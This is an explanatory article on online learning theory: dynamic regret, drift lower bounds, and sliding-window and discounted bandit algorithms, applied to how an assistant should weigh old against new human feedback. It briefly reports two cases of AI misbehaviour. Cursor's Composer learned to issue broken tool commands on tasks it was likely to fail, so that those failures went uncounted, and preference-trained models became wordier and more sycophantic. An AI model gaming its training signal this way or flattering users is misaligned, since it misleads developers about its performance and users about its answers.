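# How Fast an Aligned Agent Should Abandon Learned Behavior When Feedback Drifts

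## Drifting feedback, regret and the terms of the question

An agent that learns from human feedback bases its behavior on people's past judgments. If people's preferences later change, part of that behavior becomes wrong, and newer feedback starts to disagree with older feedback. The agent then needs a rule for how much weight to give recent feedback relative to older feedback. It may revise too slowly and keep giving people what they no longer want, or revise too quickly and drop good habits because of a few stray ratings. Online learning theory, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions under feedback, measures the combined loss from both mistakes as dynamic regret.

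In AI safety research, an aligned agent acts on what the people it serves want, or on what is good for them, and not just on whatever earns a high score. When its feedback changes, it should therefore change its behavior only if something about the people or their situation has changed too.

Suppose an assistant answers one user's questions and can write each answer in a terse or a detailed style. After every answer, the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For the first 50 questions, terse answers have an 80% chance of a thumbs-up and detailed answers have a 40% chance. From question 51 onward, these chances are swapped. The assistant sees only the clicks and isn't told about the change. How soon should it switch to detailed answers?

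Some deployed systems already face this question at short intervals. Composer, a coding agent from the company Cursor, learns from its users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

### The bandit problem

Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a learner has K options, usually called arms, and T rounds, called the horizon. In each round it picks one option, collects a reward, and sees no other option's reward. Each option has an average reward, which the learner doesn't know, and individual rewards vary around it. In the example, K is 2 and T is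 100. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, so an option's average reward is its chance of a thumbs-up.

Since the learner sees nothing of the options it passes over, it has to explore by occasionally choosing something other than its current favorite to find out how good it is. Each trial gives up reward if the favorite really was better. When the averages never move, a learner can explore a lot early on and less and less later. When they drift, exploring less is risky because an option the learner has stopped trying may become the best one. Suppose that terse answers had stayed at 80% and detailed answers had risen from 40% to 95%. An assistant that had settled on terse answers would keep receiving the same mix of clicks, so it couldn't tell from its records that detailed answers were now better.

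### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with some benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal once averages move. Write μₜ(k) for the average reward of option k in round t, and aₜ for the option the learner picks. Static regret compares the learner with the single option that is best over the whole horizon:

static regret = maxₖ Σₜ μₜ(k) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

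Dynamic regret compares it with the currently best option in every round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₖ μₜ(k) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

The formulas differ only in whether one picks the best option for the total over all rounds or for each round separately. In the example, using either style for all 100 rounds earns 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.4 = 60 thumbs-ups on average, so the static benchmark is 60. The dynamic benchmark is 100 × 0.8 = 80.

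| What the assistant does | Average thumbs-ups | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes terse answers | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Flips a coin for every answer | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Switches to detailed answers ten rounds late | 76 | −16 | 4 |
| Switches exactly at round 51 | 80 | −20 | 0 |

An assistant that always gives terse answers has zero static regret, and so does one that learns nothing and flips a coin. Both miss a quarter of the thumbs-ups they could have had. A longer horizon doesn't help, because with a switch halfway through, the gap is always 0.2 × T. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) makes the general point that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) accordingly ranks dynamic regret guarantees as strictly stronger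 than static ones, and *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) calls static regret an insufficient guide to designing algorithms for changing environments.

Dynamic regret measures a learner against the best option at every moment, which no real learner could always know. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) gives examples of environments, some of which barely change, where even an optimal agent's dynamic regret grows in proportion to T. A high figure may therefore reflect a hard environment rather than a bad learner. Comparing two learners in the same environment is usually more informative than looking at either figure alone.

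How well any learner can do depends on how much the averages move, and researchers measure that movement in two ways. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, count breakpoints, the rounds at which average rewards change abruptly; L will stand for their number. Besbes and colleagues instead cap the total movement with a variation budget V:

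Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V

Each round adds only the largest change among the options to the variation budget V. In the example, both averages jump by 0.4 at once, so V is 0.4 rather than 0.8, and L is 1. If the same exchange happened in 40 steps of 0.01, V would still be 0.4, but there would be 40 changes. A variation budget therefore suits gradual changes in taste, while a count of breakpoints suits abrupt ones. Besbes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the dynamic regret that every learner must suffer in some environment with a given V.

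### Feedback in the form of comparisons

A thumbs-up is itself a reward, but much of the feedback behind today's language models is preference feedback, in which a person picks the better of two answers without scoring either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer, and a single comparison can't show which of these differences led to the choice.

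The standard way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer a hidden reward r and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks an answer 50% of the time if its reward equals the alternative's, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these percentages. If the user used to pick the detailed answer over the terse one 27% of the time and now picks it 73% of the time, the model implies that its reward relative to the terse answer went from −1 to +1. These choices don't show whether the reward for detailed answers rose or the reward for terse ones fell. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) accounts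 for drift by letting the reward depend on the date of the comparison as well as on the answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Liu and colleagues survey, uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from a reference version of itself.

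### Noise, drift and corruption

Suppose the last few ratings favor detailed answers. The cause could be noise, drift or corruption, and the right response depends on which it is.

Noise is the variation of individual judgments around a fixed average. In the first half of the example, the user's taste is constant, but with five ratings of each style, detailed answers will score as well as or better than terse ones about one time in seven. More data averages out the noise, so with twenty ratings of each style this happens less than one time in a hundred. Using several raters adds noise because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, two reasonable annotators may disagree.

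Drift is a real change in what people want or in what serves them. Son and colleagues list new information, a different mix of people giving the feedback, and social influence among its causes. It can be sudden or gradual, and *HorizonBench* (2026) found that some life events shifted people's preferences within weeks. Adding more old data does not correct for drift. Son and colleagues point out that methods assuming fixed preferences treat the disagreement between old and new comparisons as noise, and so give old judgments the same weight as new ones.

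Corruption is a change in the feedback that does not reflect what people want or what serves them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a bandit model of it. The learner sees an altered reward r′ₜ(k) in place of the true reward rₜ(k), and the corruption budget C adds up the largest alteration in each round:

C = Σₜ maxₖ |r′ₜ(k) − rₜ(k)|

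Their examples include bots that repeatedly load an advertisement without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular, fake restaurant reviews by competitors, and construction work next door to a restaurant, which puts diners off for a while without anyone meaning harm. The construction case fits badly with the others because the diners do have a worse evening. The change is genuine, and the reason for a learner to discount it is that it will pass, not that it is false.

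Feedback can be corrupted without an attacker. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which its model Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, so these failures never counted against the model. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Sincere ratings can mislead too. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 contributors to the PRISM data to compare models. They found that training on preferences had made the models wordier and more sycophantic, traits that users reward in short-term evaluations. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings after they had acted on the answers. So if the assistant's detailed answers start to earn more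 thumbs-ups, the user may want the detail or may just be taking length as a sign of effort.

When some rewards are false, a definition of regret must specify which rewards count. Lykouris and colleagues' formula uses the altered rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the true averages, which suits an aligned agent better because collecting fake thumbs-ups helps no one. The two regret totals differ by at most on the order of C, according to a theorem cited in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025).

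Drift and corruption can produce the same record. Suppose the clicks look just as they do in the example, with detailed answers ahead from round 51, but the user's taste never changed and somebody tampered with the ratings. Staying with terse answers now earns 80 genuine thumbs-ups and switching earns 60, the reverse of the earlier result. The change uses up 0.4 of V, once, if it is counted as drift, but about 20 of C if it is counted as corruption, because the tampering has to continue at an average of 0.4 per round for all 50 remaining rounds. A learner that relies on C being small therefore also relies on false feedback being short-lived.

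### What it means to abandon learned behavior

To abandon learned behavior, in this setting, is to take weight away from old feedback. The assistant does not lose the ability to write tersely; ratings from before the change just count for less in the choice of style. Garivier and Moulines analyze two rules of this kind. A sliding window uses the last τ rounds and ignores everything earlier. Discounting shrinks the weight of all past feedback in each new round by a factor γ, a number below 1, and estimates an option's reward from the rounds in which the learner chose it:

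estimate = Σ (γ^age × reward) / Σ γ^age

A rating ten rounds old counts 35% as much as a new one when γ = 0.9, and 90% as much when γ = 0.99. The memory length, roughly the number of past rounds that still influence the choice, is about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, γ discounts future rewards.) A restart is the extreme case, in which everything before a certain round gets zero weight. Son and colleagues apply discounting to language models by giving older comparisons less weight in the training objective.

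Suppose the assistant could see ratings for both styles in every round and followed the higher weighted average. Ignoring noise, if all rounds counted equally, detailed answers would only draw level at round 100, the last round. With a window of 20 rounds, the assistant would switch after about ten rounds of new ratings, and with γ = 0.9, after about seven. A window of five would be faster still, but it would leave the assistant with only five ratings per style and that one-in-seven chance of a tie or a false lead while nothing has changed. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting, because using few past observations leaves a large random error, while using many biases the estimate toward conditions that may no longer hold.

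There are five main answers to how fast the old weights should fall.

- Forget at a fixed rate, with a memory length that depends on how much drift one expects and not on what the latest ratings show.
- Keep the whole record until a statistical test detects a change, and then restart.
- Weigh each piece of feedback by how long it is likely to stay true, so that evidence of a lasting taste counts for more than evidence of a passing mood.
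- Hold on to learned behavior while the feedback may be corrupt, and move only when the new evidence is more than tampering or error could plausibly explain.
- Follow only those changes that the person would endorse, even if that means declining to follow a shift in taste that is perfectly real.

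## The lower limit on the cost of tracking a drifting reward

A learner that tracks a drifting reward always loses something, because finding out which option is now best takes many rounds, and the answer may change in the meantime. Besbes and colleagues proved a minimum for this loss. Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1, like a thumbs-down or a thumbs-up, that there are at least two options, and that the variation budget V lies between 1/K and T/K. Then for every learner there is some environment within the budget in which

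dynamic regret ≥ C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, V or T. The result covers every rule for choosing options from past choices and rewards, including rules that use randomness and rules tuned to V. An algorithm in the same paper comes within a factor of order (log K)^(1/3) of the limit, so the limit can be raised by at most that factor.

Drift makes regret much larger. When average rewards never change, good learners keep their regret to the order of √(KT), which is about 450 for two options and 100,000 rounds. With a drift budget of V = 1, the formula above gives about 2,700 if C is left out. That budget allows one swing from 0% to 100% approval, or a hundred changes of one percentage point.

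### Deriving the limit

The proof constructs environments that are hard for any learner. The T rounds are divided into blocks of Δ rounds each. In each block, one option picked at random has an average reward of 1/2 + ε throughout, while all the others have 1/2. The picks are independent, so nothing the learner found out in earlier blocks helps it in the next one.

Within a block, the learner has to find the good option from noisy rewards. Distinguishing an average reward of 1/2 + ε from one of 1/2 takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, so finding the good option among K candidates takes on the order of K/ε² rounds. If the block is shorter than that, the learner will choose the wrong options for much of it. The largest gap ε that can go undetected throughout a block of Δ rounds is therefore about √(K/Δ).

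To make this rigorous, Besbes and colleagues compare the block with a dummy block in which every option averages 1/2. In the dummy block, the learner has no reason to favor any option, and its Δ choices give each option Δ/K trials on average. With so few trials, making one option slightly better barely changes the likely feedback, so the learner can't choose that option much more often than in the dummy block. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For 0-or-1 rewards, if the gap is at most one-eighth of √(K/Δ), every learner loses at least a quarter of the gap per round on average.

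The rest is arithmetic. Leaving out constants, the loss in one block is Δ × ε = √(KΔ). There are T/Δ blocks, so the total is T × √(K/Δ), which grows as the blocks get shorter. The variation budget limits how short they can be. Whenever the good option changes, one average falls by ε and another rises by ε, which uses up ε of the budget:

(T/Δ) × ε ≤ V, and with ε = √(K/Δ), Δ ≥ K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

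Putting the shortest permitted block into T × √(K/Δ) gives (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Here are the figures for two options and 100,000 rounds, again without constants:

| | V = 1 | V = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Block length | 2,700 rounds | 680 rounds |
| Number of blocks | 37 | 147 |
| Gap between the options | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Dynamic regret | 2,700 | 5,400 |

Eight times as much drift makes the blocks a quarter as long and doubles the regret. With V = 1, the better option earns a thumbs-up 52.7% of the time and the worse one 50%. After 300 ratings of each, the worse option will still have more thumbs-ups about one time in four.

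These regret figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. In the V = 1 environment, a learner would lose 2,700 by picking the worse option in every round, and half that by flipping a coin. For the same K, T and V, Zhang's constants give a lower bound of about 170, and the upper bound that Besbes and colleagues prove for their algorithm is about 11,000. The theorem therefore determines how the minimum loss grows with K, V and T much more precisely than it determines the loss in any particular case.

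### How long a learner should remember

The block length is also the right order for a learner's memory. Take a learner with a sliding window of w rounds. With K options to estimate from w noisy rewards, its error in each round is about √(K/w), which adds up to T × √(K/w) over the horizon. Its other problem is stale feedback. A change in the averages can mislead it for up to w rounds, until the old ratings have left the window, and this adds up to about w × V. The two costs are equal when

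w = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) proves a bound with the same two parts for learners that restart every w rounds. The table shows both parts for K = 2, T = 100,000 and V = 1, without constants.

| Memory length w | Cost of noise | Cost of stale feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 | 5,400 | 700 | 6,100 |
| 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 5,400 |
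| 10,800 | 1,400 | 10,800 | 12,200 |

A memory four times too short adds about 13% to the total loss here, while one four times too long more than doubles it. This is because the loss from noise falls only with the square root of the memory length, while the loss from stale feedback rises in proportion to it. A designer who is unsure how much drift to expect therefore has reason to err on the short side, at least when the drift may be as harmful as the drift budget allows.

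The rule depends only on V/T, the drift per round. A learner facing twice as many rounds and twice as much total drift should therefore keep the same memory length. If the drift per round is one-eighth as large, the memory should be four times as long.

A designer who underestimates V will choose too long a memory. If the learner keeps 2,700 rounds because its designer expected V = 1, but V is really 8, the loss from stale feedback is 21,700 and the total loss is 24,400, compared with a total of 10,900 for the correct memory of 680 rounds. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes et al.) gives a similar example, in which a learner tuned for a constant V faces a V that grows like T^(1/4), and the guarantee on its regret worsens from order T^(3/4) to order T^(11/12).

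A learner with more parameters to estimate needs to use more past rounds. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) considers rewards that are a weighted sum of d features of the chosen option, where the weights drift a total distance V. It uses the same block argument to prove that regret must be at least of order d^(2/3) × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and it reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a sliding window of about d^(2/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. For ten features, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, the window is about 10,000 rounds. The block construction has since become a standard tool, and *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses it to prove its own lower bound.

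### How the limit varies with the drift

Dividing the limit by T gives an average loss per round of order (KV/T)^(1/3). If V stays fixed as the horizon grows, this average shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds. If V grows in proportion to T, the average doesn't shrink. With two options and a steady drift of 1 per 100,000 rounds, it is about 0.027 per round (ignoring constants), whether the learner runs for 100,000 rounds or ten million. Besbes and colleagues note that V grows in this way when rewards follow Brownian motion, a kind of random wandering. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) cites an upper bound with the same cube-root dependence on the drift rate. If no option's average reward moves by more than δ in any round, a learner that knows δ can keep its regret to about δ^(1/3) × T.

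A learner serving people whose tastes keep changing will always lag somewhat behind them. More data from the same people doesn't close the gap, because their tastes drift further while the learner collects it.

At the other extreme, drift can be too small to matter. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes and colleagues compute critical variation scales, the values of V at which the reward lost to tracking drift falls to the reward lost to learning in a stable environment. Their learner chooses from a continuous range, as an assistant might choose the length of an answer, and the critical scale is 1/√T in two of the three settings they compare. With K options, setting (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) equal to √(KT) gives V = √(K/T), or about 0.0045 for two options and 100,000 rounds. At this V, the memory rule gives w = T, so the learner should never forget anything. This threshold corresponds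 to a total change of less than half a percentage point in the user's approval rates over 100,000 answers.

The lower limit is much smaller in the paper's third setting, where the learner sees a noisy version of the slope, which indicates which way to move and how far off it is. The learner's loss also grows at least with the square of its distance from the best point, so small misses add little loss. The limit in this setting is of order √(VT), which is about 320 for V = 1 and 100,000 rounds, compared with about 2,200 for V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A thumbs-up on an answer doesn't provide this slope information, because it doesn't indicate whether a longer answer would have been better.

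The number of breakpoints also matters, because L breakpoints divide the horizon into L + 1 stable stretches. A learner that started afresh at each breakpoint would lose about √(K × length) per stretch, or at most √(K(L+1)T) in total. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites an existing algorithm that achieves a square-root rate of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, against any sequence of choices with a given number of switches.

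With two options, 100,000 rounds and one breakpoint, this formula gives about 630, well below 2,700. The two rates are consistent, because the hard environment for V = 1 has 37 blocks and therefore 36 breakpoints, and putting L = 36 into the square-root formula gives 2,700 again. The learner loses far more when a budget of 1 is spread over dozens of changes that are each hard to see than when it all goes into one large jump. The single swap between terse and detailed answers is a jump of this kind, so it is the easier drift to handle. If L grows in proportion to T, the square-root formula also gives a loss proportional to T.

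Requiring average rewards to move continuously, without sudden jumps, does not make drift easier to track. Jia and colleagues prove the same T^(2/3) limit for this case. If the slope of each average also changes gradually over the horizon, the best achievable rate falls to T^(3/5), up to logarithmic factors. For 100,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 2,200 and T^(3/5) is 1,000. The algorithm that achieves the T^(3/5) rate restarts from time to time and does not estimate the slope. Jia and colleagues conjecture that as drift becomes smoother, the rate approaches the √T of a stable environment. Whether the slope of people's preferences changes gradually is an empirical question, and a life event that shifts those preferences within weeks may well break the assumption.

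### Noise and monitoring

In the block argument, the learner loses because its feedback is noisy. One might therefore hope that cleaner feedback, from more careful raters for instance, would remove the cost of drift. Zhang shows that it removes only part of it. Let Q be the sum over all rounds of the largest reward variance among the options in that round. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, Q is at most T/4. For a learner that knows V and Q, the best achievable worst-case regret is, up to constants and one logarithmic factor,

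min{T, K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V)}

The T at the front is there only because no agent can lose more than 1 per round. The table lists the other terms for K = 2, T = 100,000 and V = 1, first with the highest possible noise variance, then with a hundredth of that variance, and then with no noise.

| Term | What the learner pays for | Q = 25,000 | Q = 250 | Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
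| K | Trying every option once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| √(KQ) | Telling options apart when averages are fixed | 220 | 22 | 0 |
| (KQVT)^(1/3) | Estimating averages again as they drift | 1,710 | 370 | 0 |
| √(KT) × min(V, √V) | Checking options it has stopped using | 450 | 450 | 450 |

When Q is proportional to T, the third term is the familiar (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The last term doesn't contain Q, so it remains even if every reward is perfectly consistent.

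Suppose terse answers always earn exactly 0.5 and detailed answers exactly 0.5 − g, until at some unknown round detailed answers rise to 0.5 + g. One detailed answer after that round would reveal the change. But an assistant that has settled on terse answers has to write a detailed one now and then to check, and it loses g each time it checks before the change. If it checks every h rounds, it loses up to g × T/h on checks over T rounds, and it may notice the improvement h rounds late, which loses about another g × h. The total loss is smallest when h = √T, or about 316 rounds between checks when T is 100,000. Zhang proves that no other schedule, including a random one, improves on the order of this loss. With K options, the order is g × √(KT).

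The factor min(V, √V) reflects how much a hidden improvement can matter. If V is below 1, a learner with noiseless rewards can try every option once and permanently drop any that is more than 2V behind the best, because rewards cannot drift enough for it to catch up. The remaining options are close to the best, so checking them loses little reward, and the total loss is V × √(KT). If V is above 1, large improvements can happen repeatedly, and the total loss becomes √(KVT).

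Zhang's analysis also refines the memory rule. For V of at least 1, the restart period is the larger of two lengths, (KQT/V²)^(1/3) and √(KT/V), capped at the horizon. The first averages out noise and has the same form as the earlier rule when Q is proportional to T. The second spreads the loss from trying every option again after each restart over enough rounds. In the example, they are 1,710 and 450 rounds at the highest noise level. With a hundredth of the variance, the first drops to 370, so the second is larger and the learner should restart about every 450 rounds. Cleaner feedback thus justifies a shorter memory, but only down to the second length. Once Q falls below √(KVT), which is about 450 here, or an average variance of 0.0045 per round, further improvements in the feedback hardly reduce the loss, most of which then comes from trying every option again.

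### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem of Besbes and colleagues concerns the worst environment that a budget permits. A learner won't necessarily lose thousands of thumbs-ups in every environment with V = 1, and the cases of few breakpoints and smooth drift show that some are much easier. But the worst case doesn't require an opponent. The good option in each block is chosen at random, regardless of what the learner does, so ordinary changes in taste could in principle be just as hard to follow.

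The analysis also treats V as given. The lower limit applies even to learners that don't know V, but a designer needs some estimate of V to use the memory rule, and the clicks don't provide one. The 2019 journal version of Besbes and colleagues' paper left open whether a learner could do nearly as well without knowing V in advance. Zhang proves that, for noiseless rewards, no single learner can match the best rate for every V, because a learner that keeps losses very low in stable periods checks too rarely to catch a change.

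Besbes and colleagues also explicitly assume that average rewards don't depend on what the learner did earlier. This is reasonable for a slot machine, but less so for an assistant that someone uses every day. If months of terse answers lead a user to prefer them, the assistant has caused part of the drift it is tracking. Neither the theorem nor the memory rule covers that case.

Finally, the theorem defines regret using the same rewards that generate the feedback, so in the earlier example of tampered ratings, an assistant that quickly switches to detailed answers has low regret. The limit applies to tracking whatever the feedback measures, whether or not that is what the user wants.

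## The case for forgetting at a fixed rate

A designer who can estimate the drift can set the memory length once and let old feedback expire on that schedule, regardless of the latest ratings. Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that this is close to the best any learner can do. If the designer knows V, periodic restarts and a sliding window both keep worst-case regret to the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is also the order of the lower bound. Discounting matches that order up to a factor of log T.

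The schedule is also simple and predictable. The learner never has to detect whether people have changed, so it can't miss a change or react to a false alarm. An auditor can work out in advance when a rating given today will stop counting, without knowing anything about the user.

### Windows, discounts and restarts

Most of these learners build on upper confidence bounds (UCB). A UCB learner gives each option an index, equal to its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest index. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the option more often, so an option can have a high index because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

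Garivier and Moulines introduced a sliding-window version, SW-UCB, which computes both parts from the last τ rounds only. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index of option k in round t is

average reward of k in the window + √(ξ × log(min(t, τ)) / N(k))

Here N(k) is the number of times the learner chose k within the window, and ξ is a constant above 1/2. If the window is 1,000 rounds, ξ = 0.6, and the user likes 80% of terse answers and 40% of detailed ones, then, ignoring noise, the two indices are equal when the window contains about 19 detailed answers and 981 terse ones. Whenever one of the 19 drops out of the window, the bonus for detailed answers rises and the assistant soon writes another. It keeps making these checks indefinitely, and gets about eight fewer thumbs-ups per 1,000 answers than if it always answered tersely.

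Discounted UCB, or D-UCB, is an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári that Garivier and Moulines analyzed. It replaces the window average with the discounted average and counts each past choice of k at its discounted weight:

discounted average of k + 2 × √(ξ × log(n) / Nγ(k)), where Nγ(k) = Σ γ^age over the rounds in which the learner chose k

The number n is the sum of Nγ(k) over all options and never exceeds the memory length, 1/(1 − γ).

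Other learners restart an ordinary bandit algorithm every τ rounds. Wei and Srivastava do this with MOSS, a variant of UCB whose bonus for an option falls to zero once the learner has tried that option τ/K times. They consider restarts crude because the learner loses reward quickly just after each one, when it knows nothing. But a restarting or discounting learner only has to store and update a few totals per option, while a sliding window requires the learner to keep the last τ choices and rewards. Discounting never removes an old rating completely, and Wei and Srivastava attribute the extra log T in its guarantee to this.

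Garivier and Moulines also simulated three options with success rates of 50%, 30% and 40% over 10,000 rounds, except that the third option's rate was 90% between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB without forgetting detected the rise very quickly, because it had tried the third option so rarely that the option's bonus was still large. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first option, because the third option's record was full of successes. SW-UCB and D-UCB adapted quickly to both changes and performed almost equally well. In a second simulation, one option's success rate moved smoothly up and down between 10% and 90%. Both methods again tracked the better option, while UCB without forgetting did not.

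### Setting the memory length

For SW-UCB, Garivier and Moulines prove that the expected number of times the learner picks a given option while another one is better is at most

C × T × log(τ)/τ + L × τ + log²(τ)

The first term is the loss from having too little data. In each of the T/τ windows, the learner has to try every inferior option about log(τ) times to be sure it is still inferior. The factor C grows as the inverse square of the smallest gap between the option and the best one, because smaller gaps take more trials to detect. The second term is the loss from stale data. After each of the L breakpoints, old ratings can mislead the learner for up to τ rounds. The last term is small by comparison.

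Balancing the two main terms gives τ = 2√(T × log(T)/L). For D-UCB, the corresponding choice is γ = 1 − ¼√(L/T). For 100,000 rounds, the settings are as follows.

| Breakpoints | Window τ | Discount factor γ | Memory length 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,146 | 0.99921 | 1,265 |
| 10 | 679 | 0.99750 | 400 |
| 100 | 215 | 0.99209 | 126 |

Having a hundred times as many breakpoints therefore shortens the memory only tenfold. With these settings, the number of wrong choices grows like √(L × T × log T) for the window and √(L × T) × log T for discounting. Garivier and Moulines prove that no learner can keep its regret below order √T once breakpoints are possible, so for a fixed number of breakpoints both methods are within a logarithmic factor of the best rate. The weakness of these results lies in the factor C, which Garivier and Moulines treat as a constant.

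A designer who knows V but not L can choose τ with the memory-length rule from the lower limit, then set γ = 1 − 1/τ. For the earlier window of 2,700 rounds, this gives a discount factor of 0.99963.

Both formulas for L contain the horizon T, which the designer of an assistant may not know. If breakpoints arrive at a steady rate of r per round, Garivier and Moulines recommend τ = 2√(log(1/r)/r), which does not depend on T. With one breakpoint every 10,000 rounds on average, τ is about 600 rounds.

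If changes become rarer over time, the memory should grow. In *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, Wei and Srivastava (2018) lengthen the window in proportion to a power of the current round. When the total number of breakpoints stays bounded, that power is 1/2, so the window at round 1,000,000 is ten times as long as at round 10,000. The paper also describes a learner with an even more rigid timetable. In each cycle, it tries every option a set number of times, uses the best one for a set period, then discards those trials. The designer fixes the cycle lengths beforehand. Wei and Srivastava had in mind robots, which need to plan their routes. For an assistant, such a timetable would let users know in advance when it is going to experiment on them. However, for abrupt changes the designer must also know the smallest gap between the best option and the others.

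### How long a reversal takes

The memory length determines how long the assistant keeps giving terse answers after the user's taste reverses. Suppose, as before, that it sees ratings for both styles in every round and uses the style with the higher average. Terse answers lead by 40 percentage points until the breakpoint, and detailed answers lead by 40 points afterward.

After s rounds of new ratings, a full window of τ rounds contains s new rounds and τ − s old ones. Without noise, the average lead of terse answers is 0.4 × (τ − 2s)/τ, which reaches zero at s = τ/2. The assistant therefore reverses its choice after half a window of new ratings.

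In a discounted average with a long history, the old rounds together hold a share γˢ of the total weight after s new rounds. The lead changes hands when this share falls to one half:

γˢ = 1/2, so s = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69/(1 − γ)

Perhaps the simplest argument for forgetting at a fixed rate is that the time an agent takes to correct itself should not depend on how long it has been in service. A learner that never forgets needs as many rounds to switch its behavior as it had seen before the feedback changed. If the user's taste reverses after 1,000 rounds, a learner with a window of 200 rounds takes 100 rounds to switch, one with a discount factor of 0.995 takes 138, and one that keeps a complete record takes 1,000. If the reversal comes after 10,000 rounds, the first two delays stay the same and the third becomes 10,000.

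The window switches sooner than discounting here because its average is noisier. A discounted average gives some weight to rounds far older than its memory length, which reduces its random error. With γ = 0.995, that error matches the error of a plain average over about 400 rounds. A window of 400 rounds switches after 200 rounds, about 60 rounds later than discounting with the same noise.

This advantage depends on the size of the new lead. If terse answers led by 40 points and detailed ones now lead by only 10, four-fifths of the ratings in a window must be new before detailed answers come out ahead, which takes 320 rounds for a window of 400. In the discounted average, the weight on old ratings must fall to one-fifth, which takes 321 rounds. The window is faster for even weaker reversals, because after 400 rounds it contains no old ratings, while the discounted average still gives them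 13% of the weight.

The delay will be different for an assistant that sees ratings only for the style it chose, because it also depends on how often the assistant tries the other style. The L × τ term in the SW-UCB guarantee allows up to a full window of wrong choices after each breakpoint, which is twice the delay in the example.

### The cost of a wrong setting

Nobody knows V exactly, so a fixed schedule is only useful if it tolerates a bad guess. For a memory of m rounds, the two costs behind the memory-length rule add up to

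T × √(K/m) + V × m

Let m* be the memory at which the two errors are equal. Changing the memory to r × m* multiplies the first error by 1/√r and the second by r, so the total error is (1/√r + r)/2 times its value at m*.

| Memory compared with m* | Total loss compared with the loss at m* |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2.03 |
| 1/4 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 8.125 |

By this measure, a memory sixteen times too short does less damage than one four times too long. The total is lowest at 0.63 × m*, where it is about 5% smaller than at the balanced point.

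A designer who overestimates the drift eightfold will choose a memory four times too short, and so adds only 12.5% to the loss.

The preference for short memories comes from assuming many small changes that are hard to detect. When gaps are clear and breakpoints are few, the guarantee for SW-UCB applies. As the memory length τ grows, the loss from too little data then shrinks almost as fast as 1/τ, rather than 1/√τ. A memory four times the best length or a quarter of it therefore raises the total loss about 2.1-fold.

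Neither formula includes corrupted feedback. False ratings make up a larger share of a short memory, even if they also leave it sooner, so a designer who expects tampering has a reason to lengthen the memory.

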